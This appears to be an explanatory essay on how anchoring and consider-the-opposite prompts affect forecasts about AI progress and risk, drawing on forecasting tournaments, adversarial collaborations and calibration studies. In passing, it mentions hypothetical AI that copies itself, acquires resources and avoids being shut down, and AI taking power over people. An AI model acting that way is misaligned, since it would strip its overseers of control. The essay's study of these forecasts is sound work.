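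Forecasters can misunderstand even a carefully defined question. METR's pilot study asked what would follow if AI progress became three times faster, and defined that speedup by growth in "effective compute", a measure of the computing power behind AI models. Some forecasters' written reasons suggested that they had understood the speedup differently, which METR could see only because it had asked for reasons. A consider-the-opposite prompt that makes people write might also reveal ambiguity, though it can't remove it. For example, if a respondent's objections to 2035 are all about how slowly companies adopt new technology, the respondent was probably not forecasting what is feasible.

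### Numbers that respondents bring with them

A survey designer can change the years in a question or shuffle a list of examples, but can't change what respondents read before they opened the survey. Any AI researcher who follows the news has often seen predicted dates for advanced AI. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That August, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that artificial general intelligence might come in five to ten years.

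Some forecasters say they rely on published estimates or public statements. Karger recalls a tournament expert who cited the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which puts the existential risk from AI at about 1 in 10 over roughly a century. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. In 2025 the Institute's panel estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. Those who gave high estimates often cited a statement by Hassabis that his company was close to solving one, while those who gave low estimates mostly ignored it or dismissed it as publicity. The statement may have raised the high estimates, but optimists may just have been more inclined to quote it.

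Groups of forecasters may share a number for similar reasons. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a 2025 survey in which half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Epoch AI describes such views as fairly common in the AI safety community. The respondents may have arrived at 2030 independently, adopted it from one another, or joined the survey because they already held similar views. The AI Futures Project added an anchor to the next year's survey by giving the earlier group's median, 2030, in the post inviting people to take part. It could have withheld that figure until they had answered.

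Researchers also have an idea of what their colleagues think. In the 2023 survey, 44% said they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist, 46% a moderate amount and 10% a lot. Most respondents therefore place themselves fairly near what they believe is the consensus, and asking them what a panel will say probably makes them think more about that consensus.

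A present-day measurement can also anchor forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey asked for the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. People who started from the current record and adjusted too little would make forecasts like these, but so would sensible people who were then surprised by one unusually good model.

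Measuring the influence of public numbers would require a comparison group that hasn't seen them. Jacowitz and Kahneman had one because they collected unaided estimates before choosing their anchors, but such a group would be very hard to find among AI researchers. Researchers can be surveyed about which published forecasts they remember, but those who remember an early date may be the ones who found it convincing. Some of these numbers are also evidence, so a researcher who lists reasons why 2047 may be wrong could end up giving that figure less weight than it deserves.

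## What has moved the estimates of people with firm views on AI?

Arguments have moved people with firm views on AI risk very little. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice had people who disagreed about extinction debate each other, for four months in 2022 and eight weeks in 2023, and both times the two sides finished far apart. Other AI forecasts have moved without an arranged debate. In November 2026, a group brought its published forecast dates forward by a year or more because of a new estimate.

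### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The organisers said in their call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, that teams would write explanations good enough to change other people's views.

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams so that the two groups could argue with each other and revise again. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Participants wrote out their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words in total.

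The organisers gave cash prizes for persuasion to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say and score better the closer they get. Both rewards encourage people to understand their opponents, but neither seems to reward agreeing with them, because someone who could predict the other side's number perfectly gained nothing by adopting it.

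Ezra Karger of the Institute gave Rodriguez and Harris the median estimates, before and after, of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| | First forecast, made alone | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' figure as a multiple of superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

The gap halved in percentage points, but Karger puts little weight on this. The change is statistically significant only if the forecasts are independent, which is doubtful because the participants had spent months talking to one another. AI safety was also getting more attention at the time, which may have reassured the experts.

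Another reason for doubt is that the superforecasters' median fell, but it would have risen if each group had persuaded the other. All of the narrowing therefore came from the experts. Only about 30 AI experts answered, so a few people could have moved their median a long way.

The final forecasts differed most, in relative terms, for the near future. According to Hadshar, the experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%. The experts' median was about 37 times as high for 2050 (1.1% against 0.03%) and 8 times as high for 2100. The two groups therefore disagreed partly about when the danger would come, which the later study examined more closely.

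Some participants commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* blamed the format. One remembered that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the subject and had only their own notes. Another had never known people to change their minds in a comment thread and had wanted to set up calls. A third person wondered whether team loyalty had made both sides stubborn. One commenter put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so many experts may not have been there to argue by the end.

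Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a harsher explanation for the lack of movement. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking to confirm what they already thought, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong, than if they were carefully weighing evidence. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

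The pattern of extreme long-range forecasts is weak evidence of bias. Someone could reasonably give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100 if they think AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable than people. Misjudging other people's opinions is better evidence, since forecasters who think the consensus is close to their own number have less reason to question that number. But the misjudgment doesn't show that the number is wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the questions that have resolved, so those questions don't settle the matter either.

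### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Some readers thought the tournament had failed because its participants hadn't engaged with each other enough, or because it lacked people who could make a good case for AI risk. The Institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. In this kind of project, people who disagree work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

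For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 22 people. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

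Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Before the project, the sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky arguing that this could be the most important century in history. Each participant then had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their views about 2100. Moderators ran about 35 of these one-hour calls and kept the online discussion civil. Most of the sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind.

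Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on the best four. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
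| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics put in more than twice as many hours and hardly moved. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. In the concerned group, six lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs.

The reasons participants gave suggest that the sceptics' arguments had even less effect than this modest shift implies. Three of the six said they were responding to politics. GPT-4 had just come out, governments were taking an interest, and leading figures in AI had signed a public statement about the risk. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now seemed more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which their original model had largely left out. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one now thought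 AI more likely to take power than to wipe people out, and one gave no reason.

The participant who had left out regulation is the most interesting case for consider-the-opposite prompts, because this person noticed the omission and changed their estimate. However, the estimate changed by only three percentage points, while the median of the participant's group was more than 20 points above the sceptics'.

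### Why the gap lasted

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides simply misunderstood each other. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments for both sides, and their versions of the opposing case mostly matched what their opponents wrote. The concerned participants knew that sceptics doubt long chains of theoretical reasoning and think it would be very hard to kill everybody. The sceptics knew that their opponents expect rapid progress and think nobody knows how to make powerful AI share human goals.

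One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own list began with the opposite argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Only one concerned participant seems to have put the omitted argument that way, so the omission may not mean much. Still, selective accessibility would predict this kind of gap, because people who are used to thinking about how extinction could fail to happen may find it harder to recall the ways survival could fail.

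The researchers had hoped that the disagreement would come down to different expectations about the next few years. To test this, they asked participants how likely each crux was and what they would think about 2100 if it happened. These answers have to fit together, because a coherent forecaster's present estimate is the average of the estimates they might hold later:

present estimate = P(event) × estimate if it happens + P(no event) × estimate if it doesn't

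Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and gives a reassuring event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. Their estimate falls to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. The average of these, weighted by probability, is the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%).

The same rule limits how much a sceptic can expect to change. Someone at 0.1% can't coherently think there is more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, since a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A very low estimate should therefore usually stay low, which partly explains why the sceptics' estimates have been stable.

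The crux expected to bring the two sides closest was whether METR or a similar body would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave this finding only about a 1% chance, but that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to about 1%.

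Most of the disagreement was about the more distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of severe outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low wellbeing, and the concerned group gave 40%.

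This stemmed from different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had often wiped out less intelligent ones. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the sceptics as "somewhat anchored" on their assumption. One sceptic, summarising the other side's best arguments, wrote that the sceptics were "too anchored on irrelevancies like base rates and slower timelines".

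The sceptics' belief that change is slow is an anchor in a looser sense than the number in the wheel experiment. No one had shown them the 0.1% figure, which they derived from a general belief about history. Listing two reasons why 0.1% is too low might not affect that belief at all. The disagreement between the two sides is also about whether slow change is a misleading assumption or the most reliable fact available.

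Participants expected people they trusted to influence their views. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a trusted colleague changing their mind would suggest surprising new information, though deference to the group could also explain it.

### Why neither study tests the prompt

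Consider-the-opposite prompts ask people to come up with the reasons themselves, but in both studies the reasons came mainly from opponents. This difference probably matters a lot for people with strong opinions, because they look for faults in the other side's arguments, as Taber and Lodge's participants did. A reason that people come up with themselves at least seems plausible to them, and in Hirt and Markman's baseball study, considering an alternative worked only when the alternative seemed plausible.

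Some of the tasks came close to consider-the-opposite prompts. Summarising an opponent's case on a call means putting the opposite view into words, but people can do this well without believing any of it. The survey on the best arguments for each side came at the end of the project, probably too late to affect the forecasts. Thinking about cruxes means imagining evidence that would change one's mind. This resembles Lord, Lepper and Preston's 1984 experiments, where imagining the opposite finding helped people judge new evidence more fairly. But in the crux tasks, forecasters were asked how much an event would move their forecast, not why the forecast might already be wrong.

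Both studies also lacked a control group. To measure the effect of the arguments, the researchers would have needed similar people to make the same forecasts over the same eight weeks without talking to the other side. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how far the concerned group's median would have fallen anyway in the spring when GPT-4 came out, or how much the news of 2022 would have changed the tournament forecasts on its own.

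If selective accessibility explains how the prompt works, the prompt should have little effect on these 22 people, most of whom could already state the opposing case. Typing two reasons into a survey also seems unlikely to change their estimates much when 31 or 80 hours of discussion did not. If the prompt still moved such people by several percentage points, it would be reasonable to suspect that they were following the direction of the question, like the Würzburg students.

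### Nine months on a panel

The Institute's standing panel offers a comparison with people who have views on AI and just carry on reading the news. Of the 264 people who forecast AI's impact in both 2025 and 2026, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. The levels come from the writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is comparable to agriculture.

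The remaining quarter moved in both directions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one, so roughly 40 people became more impressed by AI and 29 became less impressed over the nine months. Some may have interpreted the same events differently, and some may just have answered a vague question slightly differently the second time. Repeating the survey after a week would have shown how much people's answers vary when nothing has happened.

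The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose by only 0.20. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the likeliest level; by 2026, they most often chose "technology of the century".

The gap between the two groups therefore fell from 0.36 levels to 0.17 in nine months, with no debates and no prizes for persuasion. Experts and superforecasters converged more than they had in four months of argument, but this may not mean that AI progress changes minds more than argument does. It is easier to agree about the impact of AI by 2040 than about extinction by 2100, since each new model is evidence about AI's impact. The Institute had also published the panel's first results in the meantime, so some superforecasters may have moved towards the experts' average because they had seen it. That would be anchoring or sensible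 deference rather than a response to new technology.

The panel's stability could still reflect either anchoring or sound judgement. The average rise suggests that AI progress slightly exceeded panellists' expectations, but they all saw the same news, so their 264 small changes are not independent evidence of a surprise.

### A published date that moves

On 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), six members of the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher" earlier. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months before, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all six thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed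 down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The biggest reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of a multiple that high by November below 4%.

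An observation that had a 4% chance or less under a forecaster's model should change the forecast a lot. If it had a 40% chance under a rival model, seeing it multiplies the odds on the rival, relative to the old model, by at least ten. Hearing a familiar argument again hardly changes the odds. For example, a sceptic expects to hear that powerful AI will be hard to control, and expects this equally whether extinction is likely or not.

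Lifland and colleagues also had a method for working out how far to move their forecast. They reran their model, kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, and got a median date of February 2027. The date was later when they also required the runs to match an estimated speedup of 1.2 times in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Because the method was explicit, readers can check whether the forecast moved about as far as the evidence implied, which they can't do when a panellist reports only a number.

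The evidence was less solid than one might expect from the size of the revision. METR's figure concerned one company, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3 times, the case for 2027 would be much weaker. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

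The revision also returned the group's forecast to the year in its earlier scenario, AI 2027, and the update's full title ends with the words "in 2027 After All". The group measured the new speedup against that scenario and found reality five months ahead of it. A critic could argue that the old date made the new evidence easier to accept, since people with strong views tend to welcome findings that agree with them. But the group had moved its forecasts later than the scenario before moving them back, which a group stuck on 2027 wouldn't have done. A harder test would be whether it moves as quickly in the other direction when new evidence points to a later date.

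### Stable or stuck?

These cases fit the view that evidence changes firm views more than arguments do. The concerned participants who explained their changes mostly pointed to events, the sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them, and the AI Futures Project moved because of an estimate. Hadshar reports that, after the tournament, superforecasters also said their median estimate of extinction by 2100 would rise from about 0.2% to 1% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070.

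But the comparison is biased against arguments. A new measurement bears directly on when AI will automate research, whereas nobody has yet observed anything that directly measures the chance of extinction. The people also differ, since the AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months as part of its work, while the sceptics had joined a project about why they disagreed with others. And METR's estimate relied partly on judgement, so evidence and argument can't be sharply separated.

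The rival explanation is that people kept their estimates because their views were well founded. One reader of the Institute's summary argued that if an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't strong enough to overcome the usual presumption against long, complicated arguments about the future. The reader added that AI safety researchers have more at stake, because being right would make them some of the most important people in history, while superforecasters would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. The reader was replying to a comment that the concerned side relies on longer arguments because it predicts a break with the past, whereas sceptics can just point out that nothing like it has ever happened. The reader agreed that this was probably true, but said it didn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable.

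The sceptics' firmness doesn't show that they are right, because the concerned group was nearly as firm. After two months of discussion, the concerned group's median estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics'. With medians that far apart, at least one group was holding to an estimate that is badly wrong, even if both reasoned sensibly from where they started. The fact that a forecaster's estimate has survived a lot of criticism is therefore very little evidence for it.

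The records from 2023 may eventually help researchers distinguish sound views from views that people are failing to update. Participants stated what they would think about 2100 if particular events happened by 2030. When one of those events occurs, researchers can compare how far each person's view moves with how far they said it would. Someone who moves much less than they said, without a good reason, is probably anchored to their old estimate. If the view moves by about the stated amount, the person is updating as planned, even if the change is too small for others to notice.

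## Does a weaker anchor mean a better-calibrated forecast?

A weaker anchor doesn't always mean a better forecast. Most experiments on consider-the-opposite measured the anchoring gap, which shows how much a number influenced people but not whether their estimates were closer to the truth. Others measured overconfidence, which is the average probability people give their answers minus the share of answers that are right. A few measured accuracy directly, using the Brier score or the size of the error. A prompt can improve one of these measures while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

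### When changing a forecast improves it

Suppose a forecaster gives probability s to an event whose true chance is q, meaning the probability that a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same information would give. The event happens with probability q, in which case the Brier score is (1 − s)². Otherwise the score is s². The expected score is:

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q)

Nothing the forecaster does can change the last term, so only the distance between s and q matters. If a prompt moves a forecaster from p up to p′, the expected score improves only if the true chance is closer to p′ than to p:

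q > (p + p′) ÷ 2

For a move from 20% to 30%, the threshold is 25%:

| True chance | Expected score at 20% | Expected score at 30% | Effect of moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.130 | Worse |
| 22% | 0.172 | 0.178 | Worse |
| 25% | 0.190 | 0.190 | None |
| 28% | 0.208 | 0.202 | Better |
| 40% | 0.280 | 0.250 | Better |

A consider-the-opposite prompt can move a forecast in the right direction and still make it worse. A forecaster who says 20% when the true chance is 15% starts too high, so reasons for a higher number can only make the forecast worse. Reasons for a lower number help if they bring the forecast down to 12%, but not if they bring it down to 5%, which is twice as far from the truth as 20%.

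The same algebra shows how much a smaller anchoring gap improves the expected score. Suppose two equally large groups forecast 20% after a low anchor and 40% after a high one. If m is the midpoint of their estimates, d is half the gap, and q is the true chance, the average squared distance from q is (m − q)² + d². If a prompt brings the groups to 28% and 32%, the midpoint stays at 30% and d² falls from 0.01 to 0.0004. The average individual's expected score therefore improves by 0.0096, whatever the true chance is. But the prompt doesn't reduce the error the two groups share, (m − q)², which is 0.04 if the true chance is 10%.

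Surveys usually report a group's average or median, which doesn't change when the gap between forecasters given low and high anchors closes evenly. A wide gap can even make the average more accurate, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. *Promoting Erroneous Divergent Opinions Increases the Wisdom of Crowds* describes four experiments, with 1,362 adults, in which researchers gave half the crowd a low anchor and the other half a high one. This made the average of all the estimates more accurate, in forecasting as well as estimation. A good debiasing prompt might have made the individual estimates more accurate but their average less accurate.

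### Reasons against an answer

The main evidence that contrary reasons improve calibration is Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*. In their first experiment, volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability that they were right. For another ten questions, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer, and rated how strong each reason was. They spent about three minutes on each question. The results for 68 people were:

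| | No reasons | All reasons for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were right | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average stated probability | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, and these people barely did better without reasons. The improvement to 0.209 is substantial. Koriat and colleagues attributed 0.017 of it to better calibration, 0.012 to choosing more right answers and 0.009 to saving high probabilities for answers more likely to be right (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding). Only the calibration gain was statistically significant by itself.

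Their second experiment is closer to a survey of people who already have a view. Two hundred volunteers chose an answer first, then wrote one reason for it, one against it, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason changed nothing. Writing a contrary reason improved the calibration part of the score from 0.015 to 0.009. Overconfidence fell from 7.4 points to 5.2, mostly because people got more answers right, though the fall could be chance. Average confidence dropped only from 71.3% to 70.4%.

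Writing one reason on each side gave no reliable improvement. It also didn't help when Koriat and colleagues had 44 people write the reasons before choosing an answer. When people wrote both kinds of reason, the contrary one often only qualified the supporting one. This casts doubt on the idea that a survey could avoid pushing AI researchers in one direction by asking for a reason on each side. The exhaustive list did help, but three minutes per question is long for a survey, and long lists can backfire.

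The volunteers also made little use of their contrary reasons. In the first experiment, they were more confident when they rated the reasons for their chosen answer as strong (a correlation of 0.56), but their confidence was unrelated to the strength of the contrary reasons. Koriat and colleagues think that writing contrary reasons lowers people's confidence in general, without helping them see which answers deserve less. If AI researchers react the same way, the prompt would slightly lower their confidence in all their forecasts, including the good ones.

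### Lawyers predicting their own cases

Replications on quiz questions are weak evidence about professionals. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) mention a 1993 study in which the technique again improved confidence judgements about general knowledge. It failed when they tried it on American lawyers. Each of 481 lawyers chose a case due for trial within a year, stated the minimum outcome they would count as a win, and gave the probability of achieving it. The researchers phoned them again after the case had ended.

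Before 212 of the lawyers estimated their probability of achieving their goal, the researchers asked them why they might fail. The average estimate was 64.3% both in this group and among the rest. About 57% of the lawyers achieved their goal, so the average estimate was more than seven points too high. Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were no better calibrated than the others.

Based on the spread of the answers, the 95% confidence interval for the prompt's effect on average confidence extends about 3.7 points either side of the estimate. The study therefore rules out an effect large enough to correct the lawyers' overconfidence, but not a one-point drop like the one in Koriat and colleagues' second experiment. Both results may be consistent with a small effect on professionals' confidence.

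Lawyers also resemble AI researchers more than students do, because they make forecasts in their own field about questions they have already thought about. They presumably knew the weak points of their cases before anyone asked. Eighteen of those asked refused to give even one reason why they might fail. But lawyers want to win and can influence the result, which is less true of most researchers answering a survey. The study also followed up only 481 of the 859 lawyers who started, losing the rest mostly because trials were postponed.

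Even among the lawyers, the prompt pushed some people the wrong way. Those who gave themselves less than about a 45% chance averaged 27% but succeeded 48% of the time, so they needed reasons why they might win, while the confident lawyers needed reasons why they might lose. Reducing overconfidence also doesn't guarantee good forecasts. A lawyer who said 57% for every case would have had no overconfidence on average, but those forecasts would have had a Brier score of about 0.245 and been useless to a client deciding whether to settle.

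### Averaging two answers

A forecaster can average a first estimate with a second one instead of replacing it. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, proposed getting the second estimate with a version of consider-the-opposite. People assume their first answer is wrong, think of a few reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a new estimate.

The average of the two answers is more accurate than the first if the second errs in the same direction by less, or in the opposite direction by less than three times as much. Herzog and Hertwig give the example of a true value of 100 and a first answer of 110. A second answer of 80 is worse than the first, but the average is 95, which is only 5 off. A second answer of 70 brings the average to 90, which is as far off as 110.

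The midpoint rule also applies to averaging the two answers. If a researcher first says 2035 for human-level AI, then 2045 after considering the opposite, the average is 2040. That is closer than 2035 if the true date is later than mid-2037. Replacing 2035 with 2045 would help only if the true date is after 2040. Averaging is therefore safer than replacing the first answer, though it gains less when the second answer is right.

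Herzog and Hertwig tested the method on 101 students at the University of Basel, who guessed the dates of 40 historical events. Averaging a student's first guess with a second one made after considering the opposite reduced the typical error by 4.1%. Averaging it with a second guess made without that prompt reduced the error by 0.3%, and averaging it with another student's guess reduced it by 7.1%. Of the 50 students who considered the opposite, 36 became more accurate and 12 became less accurate.

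White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the same data and found no advantage for considering the opposite. Students without the instructions had repeated their first guess 20% of the time, compared with under 1% for students who received them. Averaging two identical guesses leaves the error unchanged. Herzog and Hertwig used each student's median change in error across the 40 questions, so the repeats helped make the result exactly zero for many students. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, and it fell by 5.1 years in both groups.

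In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), Herzog and Hertwig accepted that the advantage depends on how researchers measure accuracy. They argued that people really are reluctant to change an answer, and that getting them to change it is part of what the method does. This is fair, but it shows only that the prompt makes people change their answers more often. The evidence that it makes them more accurate than asking twice is weak. Averaging two guesses from the same person does seem to improve accuracy, and Steegen and colleagues (2014) confirmed this in a preregistered replication.

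One step in the instructions, asking whether the first guess was too high or too low, may do harm. In *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) ran nine preregistered studies with 8,465 people. Some participants made a second guess without being asked this question, while others had to answer it first. When people predicted basketball results, their second guess moved in the right direction 64% of the time without the question and 57% with it. The average of the two guesses beat the first guess 55% of the time without the question and 50% with it.

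People who had to choose a direction were more likely to move further from the middle of the scale. For example, someone who had guessed 42% on a percentage question was more likely to go below 42%. In the first five studies, about three quarters of first guesses were already too extreme, so moving further out usually made estimates less accurate. It made them more accurate on questions where the right answer was itself extreme, because first guesses on those questions were too close to the middle.

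This matters a lot for AI forecasts because nobody knows whether the right answers are extreme. A researcher who gives a 70% chance of human-level AI by 2035, and then has to say whether that is too high or too low, may well raise it to 80%. The new forecast is better only if the true chance is above 75%.

People can also get a different second answer by estimating as someone they often disagree with would. Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022), in *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, reported gains in accuracy from this method across five experiments with 6,425 adults. A commentary, *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, traced the gains to a statistical model that ignored differences between questions. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* reconciled the two results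 with three further experiments on 2,884 people, reporting that the method helps on difficult questions and does harm on easier ones.

Questions about AI timelines are surely difficult, which is encouraging for the method. But Van de Calseyde and Efendić reported in a 2020 poster that it does much worse when the true answer is close to 0% or 100%. A sceptic who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1%, imagines an opponent who says 20%, and averages the two will arrive at about 10%. If the sceptic's first estimate was roughly right, the averaged forecast is about a hundred times too high.

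### Which way AI forecasts have been wrong

Whether a prompt helps AI experts therefore depends on which way their forecasts are wrong. The best record comes from the 2022 tournament, where 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. Four of these were about what AI could do, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the average probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

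| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The four outcomes all depended on the same wave of progress in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Still, a prompt asking why AI might improve faster than expected would have helped nearly everybody. A superforecaster who moved from 2.3% to 10% on the Olympiad question would have improved their Brier score from 0.95 to 0.81. If no AI had won gold, the move would have worsened their score by less than 0.01. On average,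 though, the move improves the score only if the true chance is above about 6%.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.6 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general instruction to consider why technology might advance faster than expected would have improved the AI forecasts and made the climate forecasts worse.

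Considering more reasons may also be less useful than looking at the trend. Across all 38 questions, individual participants did worse than both a simple rule that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation better than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. Online forecasting has done better, but not impressively. The forecasting website Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207 for its own AI forecasts on yes-or-no questions, not far below the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

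More recent forecasts have mostly erred in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders mostly overestimated it a little. Todd thinks that treating the leaders' six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have worked well.

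The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd, who had forecast more progress than most, had given AI only a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, Todd expected AI to reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

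AI companies' revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be bringing in $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even the AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project wrote as an aggressive forecast, had the largest AI company bringing in $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was bringing in about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

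Todd's comparison is less rigorous than the tournament's. Todd chose which forecasts to compare and didn't give Brier scores, and company leaders seldom attach probabilities to their statements, so nobody can score them the same way. Forecasts of the wider economy did better than forecasts of AI itself, since most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

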